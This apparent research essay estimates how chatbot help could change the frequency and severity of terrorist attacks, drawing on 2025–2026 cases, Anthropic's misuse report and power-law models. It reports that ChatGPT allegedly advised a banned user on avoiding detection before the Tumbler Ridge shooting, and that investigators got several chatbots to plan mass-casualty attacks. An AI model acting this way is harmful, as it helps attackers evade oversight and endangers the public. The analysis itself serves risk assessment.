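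Aum was unusual in wanting destruction on an apocalyptic scale, but even Asahara became sceptical of biological weapons. Bleek reports that after repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons.

More experience does not seem to make a group's attacks deadlier. In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008. Larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, and their attacks helped them grow, which led to still more attacks. Large groups killed more people overall because of this higher frequency, but the severity of each attack was unrelated to the group's size or experience.

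If AI gave small groups the competence of large ones, we would expect, based on this pattern, more attacks of about the same average severity. The worst attack would still probably be deadlier, because there would be more attacks. But the comparison is between organisations, most of which used conventional weapons, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if AI gave a small group or a lone attacker access to a kind of weapon that had been out of reach.

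### What advice could change

Missing knowledge is the easiest of these obstacles to remove with advice. A book, an expert on the telephone or a chatbot can explain facts and the order of steps. An adviser who answers follow-up questions can also help with errors throughout a long procedure. The arithmetic of the 14 steps suggests that this help would matter more than supplying one missing fact.

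Practical skill is harder to convey. Jia and colleagues distinguish expert judgement that people could put into words, but usually don't, from muscle memory and from knowledge spread across a team. Advice can supply much of the expert judgement. Muscle memory takes practice, though only weeks for the basic techniques if Jia and colleagues are right. An adviser can help diagnose a failure, but only if the user notices the problem and describes it accurately.

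AI advice could also ease the tradeoff Aum faced between secrecy and skill. Aum could not bring in outside experts without risking that one would go to the police. A chatbot could provide some of that expertise without another person knowing about the plan, unless the company that runs it notices and reports the user. Lone attackers, who already tend to avoid capture for longer, would gain the most.

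Bad judgement and poor organisation would be harder for AI to fix. Asahara had scientists around him, but they worked in a sect where disagreement was dangerous, and a better adviser would not have changed that. CSIS argues that AI can't eliminate the stress and inexperience that cause attacks to collapse, or replace the trust and coordination that complex operations need. It expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent rather than dramatically increase the number of sophisticated attacks.

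It is less clear how AI advice would affect motive. An attacker who wants publicity has little reason to give up a gun or a bomb that works, but one who wants to kill as many people as possible might switch if advice made a deadlier weapon easier to obtain.

Advice could also keep people from giving up. CSIS warns that extremist chatbots could encourage commitment and keep users engaged for long periods. Even without encouragement, a person who learns why an early attempt failed has more reason to try again. Most people seem to quit within a few months, so a small increase in persistence could lead many more to continue long enough to have a realistic chance of success.

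## Attackers who used chatbots, 2025 and 2026

Since the start of 2025, police, prosecutors and plaintiffs have described several attackers who asked chatbots for advice. Most of these cases involve guns or homemade bombs, and the attackers often had other help.

### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi

On 1 January 2025, fireworks and fuel exploded in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, US special forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before. According to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025), he had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he needed, where to buy fireworks and how to set off the explosives. The local sheriff called the use of ChatGPT a "game changer" and believed this was the first US case in which it had helped a suspect build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him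 information already available online and had warned him against illegal activity.

The explosion killed nobody else, slightly injured seven people and barely damaged the hotel. Fortune (2025) reported that the sheriff thought Livelsberger had probably planned a more damaging attack, but that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. But Livelsberger wrote that he didn't intend to kill anyone else. There is little sign that ChatGPT made much difference. Livelsberger had years of military experience, and fireworks and fuel are easy to buy. Investigators had several theories about what ignited the load, so it isn't clear that he used ChatGPT's answer about ignition.

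On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion destroyed the clinic, killed him and injured four other people (Hernandez, 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*). The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes records from an AI chat application showing that in January Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. Three days later, Daniel Park, who shared his views, came to stay for two weeks.

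Prosecutors alleged that Park had shipped Bartkus large amounts of a chemical used to make explosives, and that the two men ran experiments in a garage. Park also allegedly had an explosives recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that he started buying the chemical in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Park died in custody in June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so no trial will test these allegations. If they are true, Bartkus had materials, a partner, a recipe and almost four months to prepare after he asked the chatbot, so he could probably have carried out the attack without the chatbot's help.

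Bartkus's motive makes the case more relevant to the worst attacks. An FBI official said that Bartkus and Park didn't believe people should exist, which is close to the misanthropic beliefs that Righetti counted as possible motives for starting an epidemic. Although Bartkus had such beliefs and access to a chatbot, he chose to attack a single building with a car bomb.

A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 was much deadlier, killing more than ten people. CSIS cites a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026. The main accused, who had ties to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, reportedly used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. This doesn't show how much he learned from each, or whether he used any of it in the bomb that exploded.

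Some foiled plots are hard to classify as attempts. In April 2025, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque in Vienna. According to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of how the Islamic State uses AI, investigators found no imminent plot, but they did find ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about making and storing explosives. He appears in the statistics as an arrest, but he might not meet Righetti's test of a month's sustained effort.

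### Tumbler Ridge and a foiled murder

In February 2026 a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in one of Canada's worst school shootings. Associated Press' *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) describes chat logs quoted in a lawsuit. OpenAI had closed her account eight months before the attack because she had discussed gun violence, but she signed in with another one. According to the court filing, she told ChatGPT why she had lost the first account, and it advised her on how to avoid detection in future. It also repeatedly engaged with her fantasies of mass violence.

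These claims come from the plaintiffs in a lawsuit, who chose which logs to quote. If the claims are accurate, this is the strongest evidence from any of these cases that a chatbot made a difference. A school shooting takes little technical knowledge, so the help would have mattered by making her less likely to be stopped, and perhaps by strengthening her commitment.

OpenAI also had a chance to prevent the attack, and Broekaert and Clarke fault it for not acting appropriately on the logs it had flagged. In a Florida case from the same year, a 25-year-old man described to ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems detected the messages, the information went to the FBI, and local police arrested him, according to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026). He pleaded guilty.

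Many lone attackers already reveal their plans to friends or family, and a chatbot gives them one more place to do so. The effect of chatbots on the success rate of attacks therefore depends partly on how the company responds to what users reveal. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no company can see the conversation or act on it. CSIS counted 368,944 downloadable text-generation models on one website in May 2026, and Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters discussing such models as a way to avoid being reported.

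### Anthropic's report of September 2026

AI companies can also see misuse that never leads to an attack or an arrest. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concern conventional weapons and five biology. Anthropic selected them as its most notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is.

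A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles got the clearest practical help. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers, assigning one copy to write guidance code, another to do research and a third to review. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

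This is better evidence of uplift than any of the lone-attacker cases, because Claude did skilled work that the group would otherwise have needed people to do. But the group already had hardware and expertise, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

All five biology cases involve working scientists who got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries:

- Researchers sought help with a funding application for work on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute.
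- One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to new hosts.
- Another had Claude draft a complete funding application on how certain viruses evade the immune system, which took about an hour.
- Two others worked on toxins, largely with the stated aim of developing medicines.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", but both the headline and that phrase overstate the evidence. Anthropic's automatic filters blocked the original requests in only the first of the five cases. In the second, they confined the researcher to the company's weakest models, which it thinks gave limited and mostly clerical help. The filters let through most of the work in the other three cases because Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts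 it found, but the people behind the first case returned within days.

Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz goes through the evidence. The viruses and other pathogens involved already circulate naturally, so there are good public health reasons to study them. Military institutes, including American ones, study infections to protect their troops. The scientists may have got around Anthropic's restrictions to keep their work secret, but they could also have wanted the best tools available. To judge whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, their funding and the country's other activities.

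Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors hide their intentions, and that researchers in a secret programme may not know its purpose. Thousands of Soviet scientists worked on biological weapons while believing that their research was basic or defensive. An innocent-looking conversation could therefore come from a weapons programme, but it isn't evidence of one, and most of what Anthropic describes would look the same if the research were legitimate. It is more suspicious that a toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, but even that could be ordinary scientific or commercial confidentiality.

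Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts and judged most of them to be ordinary civilian science, but did not say how many of the rest it found concerning. None of this adds to the count of lone attackers seeking biological weapons, and Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

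### Conventional attacks or catastrophes

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that AI companies are worrying about the wrong attacks. He says they concentrate on weapons of mass destruction although terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He cites Islamic State members who asked AI for help with bombs, and a study that found Boko Haram using it to plan attacks and fix weapons.

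Brobst supports the argument by comparing two pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people, while the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, while the Islamic State's attackers in Paris killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of information. Brobst chose the pairs knowing how the attacks ended, and the attackers differed in other ways. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while the Paris attackers were a team backed by an organisation. The Boston bombers also had instructions, from an al-Qaeda magazine. Still, he is right that AI could make ordinary attacks deadlier without any new kind of weapon. The existing record also includes attacks as deadly as Oklahoma City. With an exponent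 of 2.4, about one in 52 attacks that kill at least ten people kills 168 or more.

His complaint about neglect applies less to Anthropic now that it has added filters for powerful explosives and weapons development. But *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators showed that the safeguards could fail, but not that the plans would have worked or that the chatbots were more useful than a search engine.

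Others doubt that AI will change attacks quickly. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) describes terrorists' adoption of AI as relatively slow, despite years of government warnings. CSIS expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and greatest in propaganda, recruitment and support work. It notes that terrorists usually adopt technology that is already widespread, and that small gains in competence matter most where a capable group already attacks often.

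Slow adoption doesn't limit how severe an attack can be, though. The 9/11 hijackers carried out the deadliest terrorist attack on record without a new weapon. As CSIS points out, they combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

Broekaert and Clarke also expect gradual change, but they warn against assuming that early failures will continue. They say terrorists begin with flawed experiments, improve through repetition and then make a sharp advance, which the authorities try to counter. Their example is the Islamic State's use of drones. They quote the terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he dismissed early concerns because he imagined terrorists trying to copy American military aircraft, whereas the Islamic State adapted small drones.

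They conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe, but makes more likely scenarios only moderately more severe. They use the term "gray swans" for foreseeable but unlikely disasters, such as a biological attack or a large drone swarm. A "black swan" is an event that nobody could have predicted, and their main example is 9/11. Clauset and Woodard found that 9/11 was not an outlier, which counts against that example.

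CSIS also takes catastrophic attacks seriously. It thinks most terrorist groups have little interest in them, partly because these groups have supporters to protect, and worries more about cults and individuals who simply hate society. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which attacks account for most of the expected deaths, and less about what AI can do today. If AI makes familiar attacks more frequent without changing their severity, the terrorism record supports Brobst's priorities, because most deaths come from attacks outside the deadliest 1%. But a record of bombs and shootings offers little guidance if AI lets a few people make a kind of weapon they could not have made before.

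### The selection problem

Chat logs usually become public after an attack or an arrest, when police search a suspect's devices. Nobody searches the devices of people who asked a chatbot about explosives, got a refusal or a useless answer, and gave up. Broekaert and Clarke add that many foiled plots never become public, so known cases are few partly because outsiders can see so little.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found a marked rise in such use, and Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* mentions cases in the United States, Canada, Israel and other countries. But the count of such cases also rises as more people use chatbots, because more attackers will have used them, whether or not the chatbots helped. If half of the attackers behind the 45 attacks that Europol lists for 2025 had used a chatbot in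 daily life, police could have found chat logs in 22 or 23 of those cases even if AI had no effect on any of them.

Some chat logs are also only loosely connected to the crime. Prosecutors said that a Massachusetts teenager charged with killing his mother and brother had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). These requests may be evidence of his state of mind, but they don't show that the chatbot made the killings more likely or easier.

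To measure uplift, researchers would need to compare these attackers with similar ones who had no AI. Simply comparing attackers who used chatbots with those who didn't would not be enough, because the two groups may differ in skill. If beginners are more likely to ask a chatbot for help, chatbot users could fail more often than other attackers even if the advice improved their chances.

The cases show that some attackers ask chatbots for practical help. They can't show how many of those people would have done nothing without that help, so they can't be used to estimate AI's effect on the attempt rate. They are somewhat more useful for judging its effect on success, because a detailed timeline like the one from Palm Springs can show what else an attacker had and when, and so make at least some claims about AI's role implausible.

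None of this handful of cases was a catastrophe, but there are too few to show much about how AI affects severity. On Clauset and Woodard's figures, about one deadly attack in 335 kills at least 100 people. If there had been 100 deadly attacks with AI help, and AI had no effect on severity, there would be a 74% chance that none of them killed that many. If AI had tripled the share of attacks that large, the chance would still be 41%.

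Detecting a change in the tail exponent would take even more data. Researchers would need roughly 150 to 200 AI-assisted attacks that each killed at least ten people to distinguish an exponent of 2.2 from one of 2.4 by two standard errors. Of the attacks described here, only the Delhi bombing was that deadly, and ChatGPT's role in it is unclear.

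## Four ways AI help could change the tail: a model worked on the terrorism record

Too few chatbot users have carried out attacks for anyone to measure AI's effect on severity, but we can calculate what different effects would look like. AI help could lead to more attempts, make attempts succeed more often, make the tail heavier, or give attackers a class of weapon they never had before. All four calculations start from real data, but their results are illustrations because nobody has measured the changes we apply to it.

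That starting point is the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to RAND-MIPT attacks with at least ten deaths. Under this model, each deadly attack has a 0.000027 chance (about one in 37,000) of killing at least 2,749 people, the toll of 9/11 in New York. With 13,274 deadly attacks, the expected number of attacks that large is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or about 30%.

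### More attempts

Suppose AI help doubles the number of deadly attacks and the extra ones are just like the others. The expected number of attacks then doubles at every severity, from ten deaths to a million. For 9/11-sized attacks, it doubles to 0.72, and the chance of at least one rises from 30% to 51%. The chance doesn't quite double because some of the extra large attacks would occur where there would have been one anyway.

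This result doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. Under the log-normal curve, each attack has only a 0.000009 chance of reaching 9/11's toll, and doubling the number of attacks raises the overall chance from 11% to 21%.

The 51% chance of an attack at least as deadly as 9/11 assumes that the new attackers are as dangerous as the old ones, which is doubtful. People who attack only because a chatbot made it easier are probably less skilled or less committed than people who would have attacked anyway. If each extra attack were half as likely to reach 9/11's toll, the overall chance would be 42%.

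### A better chance of success

If a plot needs six steps to work and each succeeds half the time, the whole plot succeeds 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). If AI raises the chance to 70% at every step, the plot succeeds 11.8% of the time, 7.5 times as often. If AI instead makes one step certain and leaves the other five at 50%, the plot's chance of success only doubles, to 3.1%.

The benefit grows quickly with the number of steps in the plot. Raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 70% multiplies the success rate of a three-step plot by 2.7 and that of a twelve-step plot by 57.

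Multiplying the whole terrorism record by 7.5 would be wrong, because many ordinary attacks already succeed so often that their success rate has little room to rise. If half of all attempts with some weapon already work, AI can at most double the number of successes. The success rate can rise by a much larger factor only for plots that now almost always fail.

If deadlier plots need more steps, AI help with every step also changes the shape of the tail. An attack ten times as deadly is now 25 times rarer. If each tenfold increase in severity takes one more step, raising that step's success rate from 50% to 70% would make such an attack only 18 times rarer, which lowers the exponent from 2.4 to about 2.25.

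### A heavier tail

If the exponent falls from 2.4 to 2.2 while the number of attacks with at least ten deaths stays the same, the number of attacks that kill at least x people grows by a factor of (x/10)^0.2. For attacks at least as deadly as 9/11, that factor is 3.1, and the chance of at least one over the period rises from 30% to 67%. For attacks with at least a million deaths, the factor is ten.

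Doubling the number of attacks adds more attacks at low severities, and the heavier tail adds more at high ones, with the two equal at 320 deaths. The heavier tail produces five times as many million-death attacks as doubling does. Comparing expected deaths would be misleading, because it makes doubling look worse. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the heavier tail raises the average toll from 35 to 60, a factor of 1.7, while doubling the number of attacks doubles expected deaths.

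The tenfold increase at a million deaths follows from the formula and is not a forecast, because a power law for attacks with guns and bombs must stop holding far below that number.

### A new class of weapon

The calculations so far use a single curve, but a new weapon could add a second one. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* describes the worldwide tail as a mixture of curves, one for each type of weapon, each with its own exponent and upper limit. In later data from Clauset and colleagues, the worst knife attack killed or injured 107 people, the worst firearm attack 1,058 and the worst bombing 5,213.

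In one hypothetical case, one in a million deadly attacks uses a new kind of weapon that kills between 1,000 and 10 million people, with each tenfold band in that range equally likely. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, there would be one such attack every 500 years on average. The chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the period of the record would rise only from 30% to 31%. But the expected number of attacks with at least a million deaths would be 37 times as high, and the chance of one over the same period would rise from about one in 11,000 to one in 290.

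Each attack with the new weapon would kill 1.1 million people on average. Even if only one attack in a million used it, the weapon would add about 1.1 deaths to the average for deadly attacks, which was 4.35 in the 2007 data. Yet there is a 98.7% chance that a record of 13,274 attacks would include none with the new weapon. In that case, the fitted exponent would stay at 2.4, and an analyst could not tell from the record that the risk had changed.

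For the same reason, we can't estimate the inputs to this calculation from past attacks. If the weapon could kill at most 100,000 people, it would add only 0.02 deaths per attack instead of 1.1. The inputs have to come from separate estimates of how many people would try to use the weapon and how often they would succeed, as in Righetti's model of epidemic attacks.

The table compares the four changes. Each figure is the number of attacks at or above the stated severity, divided by the number without AI.

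| Change | 100 deaths | 2,749 deaths | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attacks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Six steps at 70% instead of 50%, if every attack gained equally | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Exponent of 2.2 instead of 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 10 |
| New weapon in one of a million attacks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 37 |

### Why the exponent might move

Clauset and colleagues proposed a simple model that could explain a fall in the exponent. In it, terrorists compete with the state. The longer the terrorists plan, the deadlier their attack could be, but the more likely something is to stop them first.

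The model has two assumptions. First, potential severity grows exponentially with planning time, at rate g, because extra work adds more to a well-planned attack than to a hasty one. After time t, it is x = x₀e^(gt), where x₀ is the severity of an attack with no planning. Second, plots stop at a constant rate h, because at each stage the plotters may be arrested, die or give up. The chance that a plot survives to time t is therefore e^(−ht).

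The power law follows in two steps:

1. A plot needs a planning time of t = ln(x/x₀)/g to reach severity x.
2. Putting this time into the survival formula gives a chance of (x/x₀)^(−h/g) that the plot lasts long enough.

If plotters aim for every planning length equally often, this is also the share of attacks that reach severity x. That share is an exceedance probability, so its exponent is α − 1, which gives α = 1 + h/g. Newman describes the same mechanism for populations that grow exponentially and die out at a constant rate.

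An alpha of 2.4 means h is 1.4 times g, so 38% of plots survive each doubling of potential severity. If AI made potential severity grow 40% faster and plots stopped at the same rate as before, half would survive each doubling and alpha would fall to 2.0. Among attacks with at least ten deaths, 9/11-sized ones would become 9.5 times as common and million-death ones 100 times as common. More plots would also reach ten deaths. If every plot started at a severity of one death, the share reaching ten would rise from 4% to 10%.

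Growth 17% faster would lower alpha to 2.2, as in the earlier calculation. In the model, a modest improvement in planning could therefore greatly increase the number of catastrophic attacks.

In the 2007 paper, Clauset and colleagues instead give the formula as α = 1 − κ/λ. They describe κ as the growth of potential severity and λ, a negative number, as the effect of plots being stopped. Taken literally, this inverts the ratio, so 40% faster growth would raise alpha from 2.4 to nearly 3.0 and make catastrophes rarer. The labels are probably swapped, because they also write that a slight advantage for the state would give an alpha of 2 or a little more, which is true of 1 + h/g but not of their formula as labelled. Newman's derivation also supports 1 + h/g.

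The evidence offered for exponential growth is a comparison of two plots. Planning for 9/11 had reportedly been under way since 1996, whereas the attempted London bombings of 21 July 2005 were apparently a hurried imitation of the attacks two weeks earlier, and none of the four main charges exploded. Two examples chosen after the fact are weak support.

Differences between countries are harder to explain with the model. Counting injuries as well as deaths, Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.02 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2.51 elsewhere. The lower exponent means a heavier tail in the OECD, but the model predicts a lighter one if police in rich countries stop plots faster. To fit the data, potential severity would have to grow at least 1.5 times as fast in rich countries as elsewhere. That is possible, since industrial technology may offer more ways to kill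 many people, but terrorists may also reserve their most severe attacks for rich countries for political reasons.

Nobody has measured g or h, and every exponent above 1 corresponds to some ratio of the two. We can use the model to work out which way a change would push the tail, but not to predict that a particular chatbot would lower alpha by 0.2.

### Groups that merge and split

A rival explanation gives different predictions about AI. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues modelled terrorist cells that merge and break up, and Clauset later generalised their model with Frederik Wiegel. It has the following rules:

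- There is a large, constant pool of people inclined towards terrorism. Anyone who is killed or arrested is replaced at once.
- Two cells merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of possible relationships between their members.
- Cells sometimes break up into single individuals.
- Every cell attacks equally often, whatever its size, and the number of people it kills is proportional to its size.

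The number of cells with k members eventually settles into a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Because severity follows cell size, attack severity has the same exponent. The exponent doesn't depend on how fast cells merge, or on whether they break up because of police raids or internal quarrels.

In the planning-time model, stopping more plots makes the tail lighter. In the merging model, the exponent would stay at 2.5 even if more cells were broken up, or if AI helped cells find each other and merge faster. If AI doubled the number of people each member could kill, the exponent would still be 2.5, but there would be 2.8 times as many attacks above any given severity in the tail.

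AI could matter more by breaking the link between a group's size and the severity of its attacks. In the model, half the people in the pool are alone at any time, and there are 76 lone individuals for every cell of ten or more. If AI gave one in 76 of those individuals the capability of a ten-person cell, the number of attacks on that scale would double.

The predicted exponent of 2.5 is close to the worldwide estimate of 2.4 ± 0.1, but much further from the 1.93 ± 0.04 that Clauset and Woodard found for international attacks, and from the 2.02 ± 0.09 for OECD countries. Differences like these led Clauset and colleagues to doubt that a single exponent applies to all terrorism. The assumption that severity follows size is also questionable, because Clauset and Gleditsch found no relation between an organisation's size and the severity of its attacks. Their finding doesn't settle the question,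 since a large organisation may send out small cells.

### Ability and motive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the people who could cause a mass-casualty epidemic would rarely want to. Someone with the ability probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this negative correlation between ability and motive by raising the loner's skill to the expert's level.

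The general worry predates chatbots. Amodei quotes an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier, warning that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a RAND paper that lists non-experts with weapons of mass destruction among five hard security problems raised by advanced AI.

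Made-up numbers show how much of this argument depends on the correlation between ability and motive. Suppose that in a country of 200 million adults, one in 1,000 has the ability and one in a million has the motive. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.2. If people with the ability are a tenth as likely as the average adult to have the motive, it is 0.02. If AI gave everyone the ability, it would be 200.

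That is a 10,000-fold increase, but the correlation accounts for only a factor of ten. The other factor of 1,000 comes from spreading a rare ability to everyone, so Amodei's concern would remain serious even if experts were just as murderous as everyone else. The risk depends most on how close AI comes to giving everyone the ability.

The evidence for the correlation is mixed. Amodei acknowledges exceptions such as the mathematician Ted Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks. Only one of the 12 individual killers in Binder's data was known to have an advanced education, but most people don't have one, so this may be close to what we would expect with no correlation.

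The forecasters in Righetti's report, some of whom may have misread the question, expected the opposite pattern. Their median answers implied that biologists with doctorates were 100 times as likely to make a serious attempt as people without specialist training. If this is partly because people try what they think they can do, AI would also lead more people with the motive to make an attempt.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people AI would help most may not use it to spread a contagious disease. Such a disease could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. Righetti's estimates of how soon people give up support this last point.

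Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection" because motives change, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been willing to spend years on a plot. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he thinks attacks are unlikely to occur as soon as they become widely possible. But he sees a serious risk, across millions of people and a few years, of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

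The reply shows that the motive could arise, but not how often it does, and the expected number of attacks depends on that frequency. If 200 people had both motive and ability, the expected number of attackers would be 20 if one in ten went through with it, but 0.02 if one in 10,000 did. Amodei is right that a single success could be catastrophic, so even a low frequency would not make the risk negligible.

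He also reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In the six-step illustration, raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to between 56% and 60% would have the same effect. That gain is much smaller than the gain from raising every loner to the level of a virologist, though models have improved a great deal since those measurements.

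### Physical limits, detection and substitution

All of these calculations leave out things that could weaken the effect of AI. The most basic is the limit that Clauset and colleagues place on potential severity, which depends on the weapon, the target and the attackers' resources. Faster planning then brings more plots up to the limit but none past it. If the limit is 500 deaths and plots start with a potential severity of one death, the 40% faster growth described above would produce 12 times as many attacks at the limit.

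A limit also keeps the average finite. If no attack could kill more than 10,000 people, an alpha of 2.0 would give an average of 79 deaths among attacks that kill at least ten. Contagious diseases are the main reason to doubt that the limit will always be so low, because the number of people they kill doesn't depend on how many are near the attacker.

Better detection would raise h, the rate at which plots stop, and the planning-time model is as sensitive to h as to g. A 10% increase in h raises alpha from 2.4 to 2.54, which would cut the share of attacks with at least ten deaths that reach the size of 9/11 by more than half. If growth were 40% faster, h would also have to rise by 40% to cancel the effect.

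AI could raise h, the stopping rate, because chatbot companies can report suspicious users, or lower it, because a chatbot can replace an accomplice who might have talked. If growth were 12% faster and the stopping rate 20% lower, alpha would fall to 2.0, the same as if growth alone were 40% faster.

Companies may not keep their safeguards, either. Amodei says the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A competitor could save money by removing such filters, so he thinks legislation may have to replace voluntary measures. He also supports mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would work whether or not an attacker had used AI.

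Substitution between weapons is harder to predict. Clauset and colleagues warn that restricting one weapon will probably lead terrorists to use another that is easier to get. AI could instead draw attackers away from weapons they already know how to use. Some attempts with a new weapon would then replace ordinary attacks rather than add to them.

Switching weapons can reduce expected deaths and still make the worst attacks more likely. Suppose ten attackers give up bombs that work half the time and, when they work, kill 35 people on average, with death tolls following the power law above ten deaths. They switch to a weapon that works 1% of the time and kills 1,000 people when it does. Expected deaths fall from 175 to 100, but the chance that at least one of the ten kills 1,000 people or more rises from 0.8% to almost 10%.

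Groups that depend on local supporters would have little reason to switch, as Kempkey and colleagues note, but a lone attacker may have no supporters to lose.

### How published models divide the risk

In two published models, researchers have tried to estimate such effects. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by the research organisation SaferAI, splits the risk from hacking into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. It measures damage in dollars rather than deaths, across nine scenarios that range from amateur phishing to state espionage.

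The researchers estimate each attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps and assuming that all of them must work. They multiply the steps' probabilities, as in the six-step example, but each probability is conditional on the previous step having succeeded. This avoids some of the error that comes from treating steps as independent.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. For all nine, the researchers had a language model play five experts. The researchers considered two levels of AI, the best models of October 2025 and a hypothetical model that could solve even the hardest tasks in two hacking benchmarks. AI has advanced so much since then that the hypothetical model is probably the better guide to the present.

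With the 2025 models, AI increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges left out a small chance of very large losses, which lowered the average. The decrease is therefore partly an artefact of how the language model expressed uncertainty.

The researchers also calculated how much each factor contributed. They used logarithms so that the contributions add up to the total. If attempts double and the success rate quadruples, for example, they attribute two-thirds of the increase to the success rate. No single factor was the largest contributor across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest, because more attempts also need more infrastructure and bring a greater risk of arrest.

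The closest equivalent to a heavier tail is "target uplift", meaning that attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. The estimates showed no clear sign of it for ransomware, where AI mainly increased attacks on small businesses. For attacks on infrastructure, AI drew relatively more attackers to large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew more at small ones. These estimates came from a language model rather than observations, and for quantities such as damage they were up to 70% lower than those of the human experts.

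The human experts' estimates of total losses became more heavy-tailed as AI capability increased. These estimates describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, whereas a tail exponent describes how losses vary from one attack to the next. The heavier tail in the estimates therefore isn't evidence that the worst cyberattacks will become more common relative to small ones.

The second model, by Kempkey and colleagues, deals with terrorism directly. They ask whether wars other than those between great powers increase the risk of catastrophic terrorism as AI improves. Like Anterola and colleagues, they multiply attempt rate, success rate and severity. They then judge how likely each factor is to rise through three routes, using British intelligence's standard terms for probability, in which "likely" means 55–75% and a "realistic possibility" means 40–50%.

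| Route | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spread from war zones | Unlikely | Likely, and highly likely as AI advances | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

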